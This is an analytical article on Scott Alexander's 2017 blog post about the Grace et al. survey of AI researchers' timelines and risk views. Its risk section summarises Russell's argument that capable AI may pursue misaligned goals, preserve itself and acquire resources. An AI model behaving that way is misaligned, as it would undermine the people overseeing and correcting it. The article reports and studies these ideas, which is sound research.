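# Scott Alexander's "SSC Journal Club: AI Timelines" and the 2016 survey of AI researchers

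## The 2016 survey and Alexander's post about it

*SSC Journal Club: AI Timelines* is a blog post by Scott Alexander, published on 8 June 2017. It reviews a survey by Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 352 artificial intelligence researchers estimated when machines would overtake human workers. Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started the blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. On Slate Star Codex he wrote about medicine, philosophy, politics and the future of technology, and many of his readers came from the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in how to reason well.

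In medicine, a journal club is a meeting where colleagues read and critique a paper. Alexander borrowed the name for posts on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that each critiqued a single piece of research. His 2017 *SSC Journal Club* post on serotonin receptors, for instance, discussed a review article by Robin Carhart-Harris and David Nutt on what serotonin does in the brain.

Alexander had been waiting some years for a new survey of AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) had reported a poll from 2012 and 2013. Since then, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had advanced rapidly, and AlphaGo had beaten human champions at Go. Alexander wanted to know what mainstream researchers now expected, and his short answer was "a lot of different things".

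The post has five brief parts. Alexander first gives the headline dates and argues that they shift too much and hide too much disagreement to count as an expert verdict. He then goes through the predictions for particular tasks and jobs, and pokes some fun at AI researchers for ranking their own job as the hardest to automate. The third part, which he says interests him most, is about the danger of advanced AI. The fourth is a comparison with Müller and Bostrom. In the last, he discusses how much priority society should give to safety research, and says he is puzzled that researchers who accept the arguments for concern are mostly not concerned.

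Alexander ends the post by thanking the survey's authors in exaggerated terms, then adds in parentheses, "I might have forgotten to mention that the lead author is my girlfriend." He means Katja Grace, and says, clearly joking, that this has not biased his praise. The relationship is relevant to his praise of the survey's quality. It matters less for his two main arguments, because they rest on figures that anyone can look up in the paper.

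### Who answered, and what they answered

Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. It became the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The later rounds were much bigger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers.

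For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues targeted everyone who had published in 2015 at two leading machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They contacted 1,634 authors and got 352 replies, or 21%, between 3 May and 28 June. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views on AI would have no special reason to reply.

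Four in five researchers did not answer the survey, and they may have thought differently from those who did. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents and called the differences small, but neither of the main gaps is likely to be due to chance. Respondents had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). However, neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. Region did, with researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia giving much earlier dates than those from North America. Both regions had about the same share among respondents as among non-respondents. Alexander's description of the sample as "a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion" seems fair on this evidence, though comparing careers cannot show whether non-respondents held other opinions.

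Each person got a random subset of the questions, so each result is based on fewer than 352 answers. The section on milestones covered 32 narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and each respondent to that section saw four of them. The milestone with the fewest answers had only 24.

Two of the questions produced the headline dates. Most respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, which the survey defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the rest of the wording. Respondents were to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They were also to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so a machine that could do a surgeon's work would count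 even if no hospital would buy it.

A smaller group estimated when labor would be fully automated, meaning that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. They first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). Then they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it, and finally they gave a date for all occupations.

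Both questions came in two forms, and each respondent saw only one:

- A fixed-probability question names a probability and asks for a time: in how many years will there be a 10% chance of HLMI, a 50% chance, a 90% chance?
- A fixed-years question names a time and asks for a probability: how likely is HLMI within 10 years, within 20, within 50?

The paper gives the middle interval of the fixed-years form as 25 years, but AI Impacts lists it as 20 and adds that a typo changed the 50-year interval to 40 in the HLMI question. The fixed-years form drew later dates, though the choice of form should make no difference to someone with a settled view, because respondents give points on the same curve of probability against time in both. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which form gives better predictions, so they averaged over the two.

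### How 352 opinions became one date

The paper's dates come from its "aggregate forecast", an average of probability curves that takes three steps to compute.

Each respondent supplies three points. Someone might put a 10% chance of HLMI at 15 years, 50% at 40 years and 90% at 100 years. (Those happen to be the median answers to the fixed-probability question.)

Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. They used the cumulative gamma distribution, F(t; k, θ), which starts at zero today and rises towards 100% as the number of years t increases. The parameter k sets the curve's shape, and θ stretches it along the time axis. For each person, they chose the k and θ that minimized the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the answers. With two parameters and three answers, the curve usually can't match all the answers exactly.

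Finally they averaged the curves. If F₁ to F_N are the curves of N respondents, the aggregate forecast for year t is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the "50% date" is the year in which F̄ reaches one half.

That date can be far from what the typical respondent believes. Suppose three researchers put the 50% point for HLMI at 20, 30 and 200 years, and each gets the simplest gamma curve, in which the chance of arrival is the same every year. The median researcher says 30 years, but at 30 years the three curves give chances of about 65%, 50% and 10%, an average of 42%. The average reaches 50% only at about 41 years, when the curves give 76%, 61% and 13%. The one sceptic has made the group's date eleven years later than the median. The mean of the three dates is 83 years, so the aggregate is not the mean either. Alexander was right to complain of a "complicated statistical construct"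 that resembled neither a mean nor a median.

Every gamma curve reaches 100% in the end, so it can't represent the view of a researcher who thinks HLMI may never come. The curve also fills in dates that respondents did not give. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent to the fixed-years question on full automation put the chance at 3% within 50 years. The date when such a respondent's estimate reaches 50% depends on the shape of the curve, which is a reason to treat the paper's most distant dates as rough.

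### The headline dates, and some slips in the post

The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years (rounded to 120 in the paper's abstract). Alexander bases his first argument on this 77-year gap between the answers to two nearly identical questions.

Grace and colleagues counted from 2016, the year of the survey. Most of Alexander's dates are one year later, which fits a count from 2017, the year of the paper. Some differ by more.

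| Forecast | Paper, years from 2016 | Year this gives | The post |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 9 | 2025 | 2026 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 45 | 2061 | 2062 |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 20 | 2036 | 2037, as a 20% chance |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 122 | 2138 | 2139 |
| Bestselling book, 50% chance | 33 | 2049 | 26 years |

The one-year shift is harmless, and Grace (2017) made it too in *Some survey results!*, her blog post of the same day, where she converted a median answer of 40 years into the year 2057. The third row contains a real error. The paper gives a 10% chance of full automation in 20 years, but the post gives a 20% chance, perhaps because Alexander wrote the number of years in place of the probability. This makes the early automation of all jobs look twice as likely as the respondents thought. The figure for a bestselling book is seven years too short, and a revision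 of the paper does not explain the difference, since *Viewpoint*, the version by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, still gives 2049. Alexander also puts full automation 125 years away in the second part of the post, although the date in the first part implies 122. None of these discrepancies affects the two 50% dates on which he bases his argument.

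### Why the dates were later than in 2012–13

Alexander expected the new survey to give earlier dates for human-level AI, because almost everyone agreed that the field had moved faster than expected in the previous five years. Instead, he wrote, the dates seemed "potentially a little bit later". Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a median of 2040 for a 50% chance and a mean of 2081, which was much later because a few people chose very distant years. Neither number is directly comparable with an aggregate forecast. Grace's post allows a fairer comparison, because it gives the simple median for the fixed-probability question, the form Müller and Bostrom had used. That median was 40 years, or 2056 counted from 2016, so the forecast had moved about sixteen years later.

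Alexander offered two explanations. One was that the surveys used different definitions. Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, while the 2016 definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, which should take longer to achieve. Grace and her co-authors chose the stricter definition deliberately, partly because they feared that respondents to earlier surveys had pictured something rather modest.

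Alexander thought the other explanation, the choice of people surveyed, was more likely. Müller and Bostrom had 170 replies from four groups. Of these, 72 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, a branch of the field committed to building human-level AI directly, and had a median of 2040. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, with a median of 2048. The remaining 55 came from members of the Greek AI association and people on a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, and each of these two groups had a median of 2050. Leaving out the specialist conferences therefore removes about ten years of the sixteen-year gap, although this result rests on only 55 people.

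A survey by Toby Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney, nearly tests the two explanations, because it kept the old definition and changed the sample. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Walsh questioned 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts in January and February 2017. He suspected, as Alexander did, that enthusiasts for general intelligence had pulled forward the dates in previous surveys.

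| Group | Year asked | Definition of HLMI | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups together | 2012–13 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors (29 replies) | 2013 | same | 2050 |
| NIPS and ICML authors | 2016 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2056 |
| General AI conference authors | 2017 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
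| Robotics experts | 2017 | same | 2065 |

If the stricter definition explained most of the difference between the surveys, the 2016 group should have given the latest date in the table. Mainstream researchers asked about the easier target gave later dates, which favours Alexander's preferred explanation. Walsh also polled 548 readers of a news website, most of them presumably not experts, and their median was 2039, almost exactly that of Müller and Bostrom's full sample.

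The test is imperfect, though, because before Walsh's respondents reached the question about HLMI, they had to judge whether machines were likely to take over each of 70 occupations within two decades. In the 2016 survey, the respondents who gave the very late dates for full automation had also thought about particular jobs first. Some of the extra years in Walsh's results may therefore come from the order of his questions, and not only from the people who answered them.

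## Whether answers that change with the wording can be a forecast

Alexander makes his first argument in a few sentences of his post on Slate Star Codex. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. The question about HLMI and the question about full automation ask about the same thing.
2. Researchers' answers to them lie 77 years apart.
3. People who hold a firm view give the same answer however the question is worded.
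4. Researchers also disagree widely with one another.
5. So researchers have no firm view of when human-level AI will arrive, and the survey mainly shows that they are unsure.

Alexander leaves step 3 unstated, but the argument depends on it. He still finds the survey useful because it shows that experts are unsure. He had often heard people say that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050, and he advised them to "be less certain about this kind of thing".

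### Whether the two questions ask the same thing

Grace and colleagues call the two questions "logically similar". AI Impacts is stricter, and points out that HLMI cannot come before full automation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation. The reverse need not hold, since people also do things that are nobody's job. So for any number of years t,

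P(HLMI within t years) ≤ P(full automation within t years).

The answers broke this rule by a wide margin. The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the other group gave full automation 0.01%, a thousand times less. Alexander therefore understated his case, because giving the earlier date to the event that has to come later is a worse inconsistency than giving two dates for one event.

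The same gap appeared in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues wrote then that they did not know the cause, and listed some possible ones. The 2016 answers allow a rough check of each.

One candidate is a difference in the instructions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people asked about full automation may have allowed for a war or some other catastrophe. They would have had to be very gloomy, though. The median chance of HLMI within 40 years, assuming no disruption, was 30%. On the same assumption, full automation within 50 years must be at least that likely. Yet the median answer for full automation within 50 years was 3%. For disruption alone to bring 30% down to 3%, respondents would have to think there was at most a one in ten chance of science getting through the next 50 years undisturbed. (This treats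 the medians of two groups as if they were one person's answers, so it is only a rough bound.)

Respondents gave late dates even before they reached the phrase "full automation of labor". That phrase sounds like a state of the economy, and may have led them to confuse feasibility with adoption and give the date when employers would actually have replaced everyone. But according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the question just before it asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, and reminded respondents "to consider feasibility, not adoption". The median date for that single occupation was 100 years away.

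Grace and colleagues also wondered whether people thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. If so, manual jobs should have seemed the hardest to automate. In 2016 the median respondent expected machines to match surgeons in 30 years and AI researchers in 50. When the 2023 respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Most of these jobs are not manual, though some healthcare work is.

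Two explanations fit the numbers better. Respondents may have taken a "task" to be something small and well defined, such as transcribing a recording. A reader suggested this in the comments under Alexander's post, imagining a respondent who hears "every task" and thinks of a car plant with no workers. Thinking about particular jobs may also make automation look harder. The group asked about HLMI, who didn't have to picture the hardest job people do, gave 40 years for everything, while the group asked about jobs gave 50 years for AI researchers alone.

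The published rounds cannot be used to distinguish between these two explanations, because everyone who estimated when full automation would happen had gone through the list of jobs first. Distinguishing them would require another group that was asked about all occupations straight away. The survey's milestones cannot have given the 2016 respondents a narrow idea of "task", because the HLMI question was in the first of seven blocks and the milestones were in the fifth.

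The choice between them matters for Alexander's argument. If a minute's thought about truck drivers and surgeons can move a forecast by decades, respondents did not hold it firmly. But if they understood "task" narrowly, they may have had steady opinions about two different things. Step 1 would then hold for the definitions but not for what respondents had in mind, and the 77-year gap would be little evidence of how sure they were.

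### Asking for a date or for a chance

Another result in the survey, which Alexander did not use, avoids this difficulty. The fixed-probability and fixed-years questions share the same definitions, so different ideas of what a "task" is cannot explain a difference between the answers. Half of the people who got the fixed-probability question gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. Other people got the fixed-years question, and their median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years was 30%.

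The medians on AI Impacts allow the same comparison for several other questions:

| Event | Median chance, people asked for a date | Median chance, people asked for a chance |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver automatable within 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Bestselling novel or story within 50 years | 90% | 62.5% |
| Surgeon automatable within 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher automatable within 50 years | 50% | 10% |
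| Full automation within 50 years | 10% | 3% |

Grace and her co-authors had seen the same effect in most of the questions when they tried them out on paid online workers, so it is not peculiar to AI researchers. It persisted in the 2023 round, where the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probability form and 34 years away in the fixed-years form.

This is better evidence for Alexander's conclusion than the 77-year gap he chose, even though the differences are smaller. Someone with a worked-out view of AI progress might still misread "task", but should not think an AI researcher's job is five times as likely to be automatable by 2066 just because the question asks for a year rather than a probability.

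Respondents also reported how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive. Only 39% chose "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" or the answer above it. Many of the forecasts were probably made up on the spot, and wording is likely to influence such forecasts the most.

### Disagreement with others and with oneself

Step 4 of the argument, that researchers disagree with one another, holds up well. The largest known divide is regional. Grace and colleagues found that the aggregate forecast for HLMI was 30 years among respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years among those from North America. In a regression that also controlled for gender, citations, seniority and the form of the question, North Americans' dates were nearly three times as far away as Asians'. The regions disagreed more about milestones they expected later. Their forecasts for automating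 truck driving were within half a year of each other (both between 10 and 11 years), while their forecasts for full automation were 64 years apart.

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), suggests that some of this apparent disagreement may come from the wording. He notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. But people who saw identical questions also disagreed widely. When the 2023 survey asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, 15% of answers were 10% or lower, and another 15% were 95% or higher.

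Researchers seem not to have known this about their field. More than half of those asked in 2016 said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. In 2023, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

Alexander goes further when he writes that what the experts say "contradicts each other and quite often themselves". The gap between the answers on HLMI and full automation can't show that experts contradicted themselves, because each person apparently saw only one of the two questions. The questionnaire labels both the HLMI block and the jobs block "1 of 7", though the printout lacks part of the logic that assigned questions, so this isn't certain. Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so the gap means that many people would have answered differently had they seen the other question. That is enough to support Alexander's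 claim that they had no firm opinion.

There are slight signs of real self-contradiction elsewhere in the survey. Everyone in the jobs group was asked when one very hard occupation would be automatable, and then when all occupations would be, including the hard one. If each person had been consistent, the median for all occupations could not have been earlier than the median for the hard one. AI Impacts reports that it was earlier, at 90 years for all occupations and 100 for the hard one. However, the paper's own table gives 100 years for all occupations, which would remove the conflict, and the conflict could also arise if a few people skipped one of the questions. Among Asian respondents, the aggregate forecast was 104 years for all jobs and 109 for AI researchers, which is also impossible, but those figures depend on the fitted curves. Some respondents probably did contradict themselves,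 but the published figures can't support the claim that this happened "quite often".

### Who was certain of human-level AI before 2050

Alexander responded to people who thought human-level AI was impossible before 2050 by saying that "a few dozen" researchers who present papers at conferences thought it was certain. He doesn't say where he got this number. The most likely source is a chart in the paper that shows the fitted curves of a random subset of respondents, several of which reach the top well before 2050.

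A respondent's curve can reach the top of the chart even if the respondent was not certain. The fixed-probability question stopped at 90%, so everything above that comes from the fitted gamma curve. If a respondent put a 50% chance at 10 years and a 90% chance at 20 years, the matching curve passes 99% before 2050 and would look like certainty on a chart. The fit can also distort answers that people did give. In a 2023 example from Adamczewski, a respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

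People who answered the fixed-years question could enter 100%, and Adamczewski reports that many respondents in 2023 entered exactly 0% or 100% for at least one question. A few researchers in 2016 may well have been certain, but we can't tell from the chart whether dozens were.

To refute the claim that no serious researcher sees any chance of human-level AI soon, Alexander only needed some who see a moderate chance, and the typical respondent did. Even when the survey fixed the number of years and asked for a probability, the median chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years was 10%. A sceptic could cite the much lower medians for full automation as evidence that the typical researcher thought human-level AI very unlikely before 2050. But the sceptic would have to explain why that question deserves more trust than the HLMI question, and nobody has a good reason. Alexander's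 advice to be less certain therefore still holds, and it applies equally to anyone who quotes only the HLMI date.

### Why all jobs came later than AI research

Alexander was also puzzled that researchers expected their own job to be automated in about 80 years but all jobs in about 125. He took theirs to be the hardest occupation to automate, so he wondered whether they had in mind some unlisted job that would take 40 years longer, or whether the gap was just "a combination of framing effects and not understanding the question".

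The figure of 80 years is doubtful, because the paper's table of regions lists it as the forecast for Europe only, with 109 years for Asia and 124 for North America. But the same puzzle appears in the simple medians, which were 50 years for AI researchers' jobs and 90 for all jobs.

Most of the puzzle goes away because the last of many jobs must become automatable later than any particular one. Suppose two jobs each have a 50% chance of being automatable by 2100, and that progress on each is independent. The chance that both are automatable by 2100 is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With ten such jobs it is about 0.1%. Now suppose that a job has the same chance of becoming automatable in every year that it isn't already, and that its total chance reaches 50% at 80 years. The chance that this job and another equally hard, independent one are both automatable reaches 50% only at about 142 years. One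 extra job is therefore more than enough to account for Alexander's figure of 125 years.

In reality jobs are not independent, because a machine that can do one kind of difficult work will probably help with others. If all jobs were automated at the same time, there would be no delay. Alexander had this in mind when he remarked that a feedback loop, in which automated AI research quickly leads to superintelligence, would fit with AI research being the last job to be automated but not with another forty years of waiting. He is right that the respondents can't have expected such a loop to automate the remaining jobs quickly. Their answers reflect an opinion about how AI will develop rather than a contradiction.

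The survey results also help with Alexander's question about an unlisted job. AI research was only the hardest of the four occupations listed in the survey. Respondents also each named a job they expected to be automated late, and the median date for those jobs was twice as far away as the one for AI research. So they did have later jobs in mind, and their date for all jobs is about what one would expect from people who had just written down a date that late.

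Alexander's other idea may be more useful. He suggested that AI researchers predicted such a late date for automating their own job because they do it every day and know how many parts it has, whereas writing a bestseller looks simple to an outsider. The comparison is a little unfair, since AI Impacts warns that the bestseller was a narrow task from a different set of questions, and that an occupation should take longer to automate than a task with a similar name. Still, if knowing the details of a job makes it look harder to automate, that could also explain why people who had just considered several jobs gave such late dates for all of them.

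### Later rounds and the search for a single date

The gap was not an accident of a small survey. It came back in both of the later rounds whose results Grace and colleagues compare in the journal version of their report:

| Round | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

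(The journal version gives 2136 for full automation in 2016, two years earlier than the original paper. It appeared in October 2025 and has no dates from the 2024 round.)

If both questions measured one underlying belief, the two dates should move together. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the full-automation date moved 26 years later. The full-automation date then moved 48 years earlier in little more than a year. Much of this instability probably comes from extending the fitted curves far into the future. Using the original paper's method, Adamczewski found that the 2023 answers didn't give an 80% chance of full automation until 2843.

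In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues used a third approach: they asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. The full-automation date therefore looks like the outlier, although human-level performance in one research area is much easier to reach than either of the other milestones.

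Alexander wrote that the authors included both questions just to test for a framing effect, but AI Impacts says the aim was to reduce the noise from any one wording by asking in several ways. Yet the published reports average over the fixed-probability and fixed-years forms and keep HLMI and full automation apart. Adamczewski thinks keeping them apart is a mistake, because readers will remember only one number. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, seven gave either date. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the full automation date. He instead pools the answers to both questions with equal weight and takes the median, which puts the 50% date at 2073. He would rather people quoted a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

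The pooled date is harder to cherry-pick, but that does not make it more accurate. Grace and colleagues now concede much of Alexander's point, writing that large wording effects suggest "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide", though they note that the average of many poor guesses is sometimes a good one. Averaging works when people's errors differ and cancel out. If a wording pushes most of the people who see it in the same direction, adding respondents does not remove the error. The 2023 survey had nearly eight times as many respondents as the first, and the gap between wordings was still 69 years. Pooling the wordings could help if their errors were in opposite directions, but with only two, we cannot tell whether the truth lies between them.

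## What the post said about researchers' views on AI risk

Alexander begins his discussion of risk by separating the question of whether advanced AI will be dangerous from the question of when it will arrive. Someone can expect it soon and think it will be safe, or expect it in a century and want preparations to start now. He complains that popular accounts merge the two questions and dismiss worries about AI because AI is far away. Later rounds of the survey support the distinction. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer, yet Grace and colleagues found that the average probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

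### Russell's argument and the answers to it

The main questions on risk came after an excerpt from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell worries that machines will become very good at making decisions that achieve whatever goals they have, not that they will become conscious. Those goals may not match human values, which are hard to define. He also argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

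Russell also explains why leaving something out of a system's goal can matter so much. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a system runs a factory solely to maximize output, and each extra tonne of waste in the river raises output even slightly, its best plan is to dump as much as possible, since nothing in the objective counts against it. Russell compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

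In 2016, 11% of respondents said this was not a real problem and 19% said it was not an important one. The other 70% agreed it was an important problem: 31% called it moderately important, 34% very important and 5% among the most important in the field. (The post and the paper's table say "important" instead of "very important", but AI Impacts includes the "very" in the wording that respondents saw.) Asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI, 63% chose "less valuable" or "much less valuable", 28% "as valuable", 7% "more valuable" and 1.4% "much more valuable". Separately, 47% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, and 11% wanted society to prioritize it less.

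Alexander concluded that people who say real AI researchers don't believe in safety research "are now just empirically wrong". The 47% supports him, but the survey defined safety research broadly. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret and policy research on how to maximize AI's public benefits, so a respondent could want more safety research without caring about Russell's problem.

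Alexander's paraphrase of Russell is less careful. By the end of the section, he says 70% of experts agree that, without a lot of research, AIs will "probably" have goals so different from ours that they could become dangerous and hostile. Russell wrote only that the goal "may not be perfectly aligned" and that the result "may be highly undesirable", and the excerpt contains no estimate of how likely this is. Three of the five possible answers also began with "Yes", which may have raised the total a little.

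Alexander was surprised that so many people accepted the problem and so few gave it priority. Since 70% of respondents called the problem at least moderately important and 63% thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems, at least 33% must have said both. But there is nothing odd about ranking a moderately important problem below others. It would be harder to reconcile calling the problem "very important" or higher with calling it less valuable to work on. Only 39% chose "very important" or higher, so the overlap could be as small as 2% of respondents. The totals are therefore consistent with nearly everyone who took the problem very seriously also thinking it at least as valuable to work on as other problems.

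### The 14% estimate

To make the puzzle sharper, Alexander estimated how many researchers held all the beliefs that ought to worry them. He multiplied three shares:

- 50% who saw at least a 10% chance of above-human AI within ten years
- 40% who thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not once such AI exists
- 70% who accepted Russell's argument

This gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14% of experts. But only 5% ranked the problem among the most important in the field, and only 1.4% said work on it was much more valuable than other work.

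The first share is probably too high. It seems to come from the aggregate forecast, which gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years. That forecast averages probabilities, so it doesn't show how many researchers expected HLMI by then. The average would be 10% if every researcher gave a 10% chance, or if one in ten were certain and the rest thought it impossible. The median respondent to the fixed-probability question put the 10% chance 15 years away, and the median respondent to the fixed-years question gave HLMI a 1% chance within ten years. For full automation of labor, the median chance within ten years was zero. Alexander's complaint about wording therefore also applies to his own estimate.

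He calculated the second share by adding half of the 21% who chose "about even" to the 12% and 17% who thought the explosion argument was likely to be correct. The true figure could be from 29% to 50%.

Multiplying the shares also assumes that the three beliefs are independent, so that people who expect AI soon are no more or less likely than others to accept Russell's argument. Without that assumption, the overlap of three shares p, q and r can lie anywhere in the range

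max(0, p + q + r − 2) ≤ overlap ≤ min(p, q, r).

Alexander's numbers are consistent with an overlap of anywhere from 0 to 40%. He knew that he lacked the individual answers and called the multiplication that gave him 14% naive. If the beliefs tend to go together, as he expected, the overlap is larger than that. Even the raw data would have given only a partial answer, because each respondent saw a random subset of the questions.

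The 5% is a share of all respondents, and some of that 5% may not belong to the 14%. If the overlap was 14%, "a third" is therefore the largest share of it that could have ranked the problem among the most important. But if the overlap was 5% or less, everyone in it could have done so, and there would be no discrepancy.

Someone could also hold all three beliefs and still think disaster unlikely. A researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance within ten years, an intelligence explosion after that a 51% chance, and badly wrong goals a 20% chance, which makes the chance of all three about 1%. Many people would think a 1% risk of catastrophe worth a lot of research, but the survey answers Alexander multiplied do not show how large respondents think a risk has to be before it becomes a priority.

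### Why two questions about an intelligence explosion got different answers

Alexander found another puzzle in the answers about an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI able to improve AI would lead to very rapid progress. About 40% of respondents thought the argument for it was more likely right than wrong. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI. He wondered whether researchers thought the argument was sound but doubted its conclusion, or didn't know what "intelligence explosion" meant.

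The second guess is wrong because the question did not contain that phrase, which is only the label in the paper's table. Respondents judged whether it was broadly correct that, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. This is a weaker claim than that machines will be vastly better at every profession within two years, because it involves only a tenfold speed-up, allows five years, and is worded with "could" instead of "will".

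Alexander's two numbers also measure different things, a share of people and a probability. By coincidence the median probability for the argument was about 40% as well, since half of the answers were at 40% or below. A third question, which he did not discuss, helps to explain the gap:

| Claim | Median probability, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Progress could become over ten times faster in under five years | about 40% |
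| Progress speeds up dramatically within two years of HLMI | 20% |
| Machines are vastly better at all professions within two years of HLMI | 10% |
| Progress speeds up dramatically within thirty years of HLMI | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better at all professions within thirty years of HLMI | 50% |

The answers look fairly consistent. Shortening the time while keeping the outcome the same lowers the median from 40% to 20%, and then changing the outcome lowers it to 10%. If the chance of a speed-up rises from 20% at two years to 80% at thirty, with the same yearly risk throughout, it is about 31% at five years, so the word "could" may account for most of the remaining difference.

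### What the figures for good and bad outcomes measure

Alexander compares the respondents' views on the long-run effects of HLMI with those in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, and concludes that the respondents closely match that survey's group of the 100 most-cited AI authors. His table has two errors. It gives 40% for a neutral outcome in the 2016 survey, where the paper has 20%, and 3% for "on balance bad" in Müller and Bostrom's full sample, where their paper has 13%.

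The 40% makes Alexander's column add up to 100%, but the column should add up to 80%. Each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes, and Grace and colleagues then took the median for each outcome separately, so the medians don't have to add up to 100%. The 5% for an extremely bad outcome means that the middle respondent thought there was a 5% chance of something that bad, not that 5% of researchers expected human extinction.

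Müller and Bostrom's figures are means, which do add up to 100% (apart from rounding). A few pessimists can raise a mean a long way while barely moving a median, so Alexander was not comparing like with like. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives both measures for the later round, which shows how much the choice matters:

| Outcome | Post's figure for 2016 | Median, 2016 | Mean, 100 most-cited authors, 2013 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
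|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 25% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 29% |
| Neutral | 40% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 9% |

The mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 8% in 2013 and 9% in 2023. This fairer comparison suggests that mainstream researchers' views changed little, but the 2013 group was small and was given a looser definition of HLMI.

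### Why researchers might accept the problem and not work on it

Alexander offers two readings of the results. The optimistic reading is that experts think things will probably be fine and everyone can calm down. The pessimistic reading is that they accept the reasons for concern but still aren't concerned. He compares this to a person who agrees that the poor's basic needs matter more than his own luxuries, and that the money he spends on luxuries could meet those needs, but won't give it away because doing so would be hard and make him look weird.

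The medians only partly support the optimistic reading. Respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but their median estimate for the chance of something like extinction was 5%, which is not reassuring.

The charity comparison doesn't quite fit either. The person in Alexander's example admits that giving would do more good, but 63% of the researchers said working on Russell's problem was less valuable than other work. The closest match would be a researcher who called the work more valuable and then did something else. Only about 8% called it more valuable, and the survey results do not show how many of them worked on it.

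Earlier in the post, Alexander suggests more charitably that researchers thought the problem was real but saw little point in working on it yet. The question included the word "today", so their answers can be read this way. Some support comes from 74 respondents who described what people most often misunderstand about AI risk. Their most common answer, given by 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is. Difficulty is a less likely explanation, since only 33% thought the problem was harder than others in AI.

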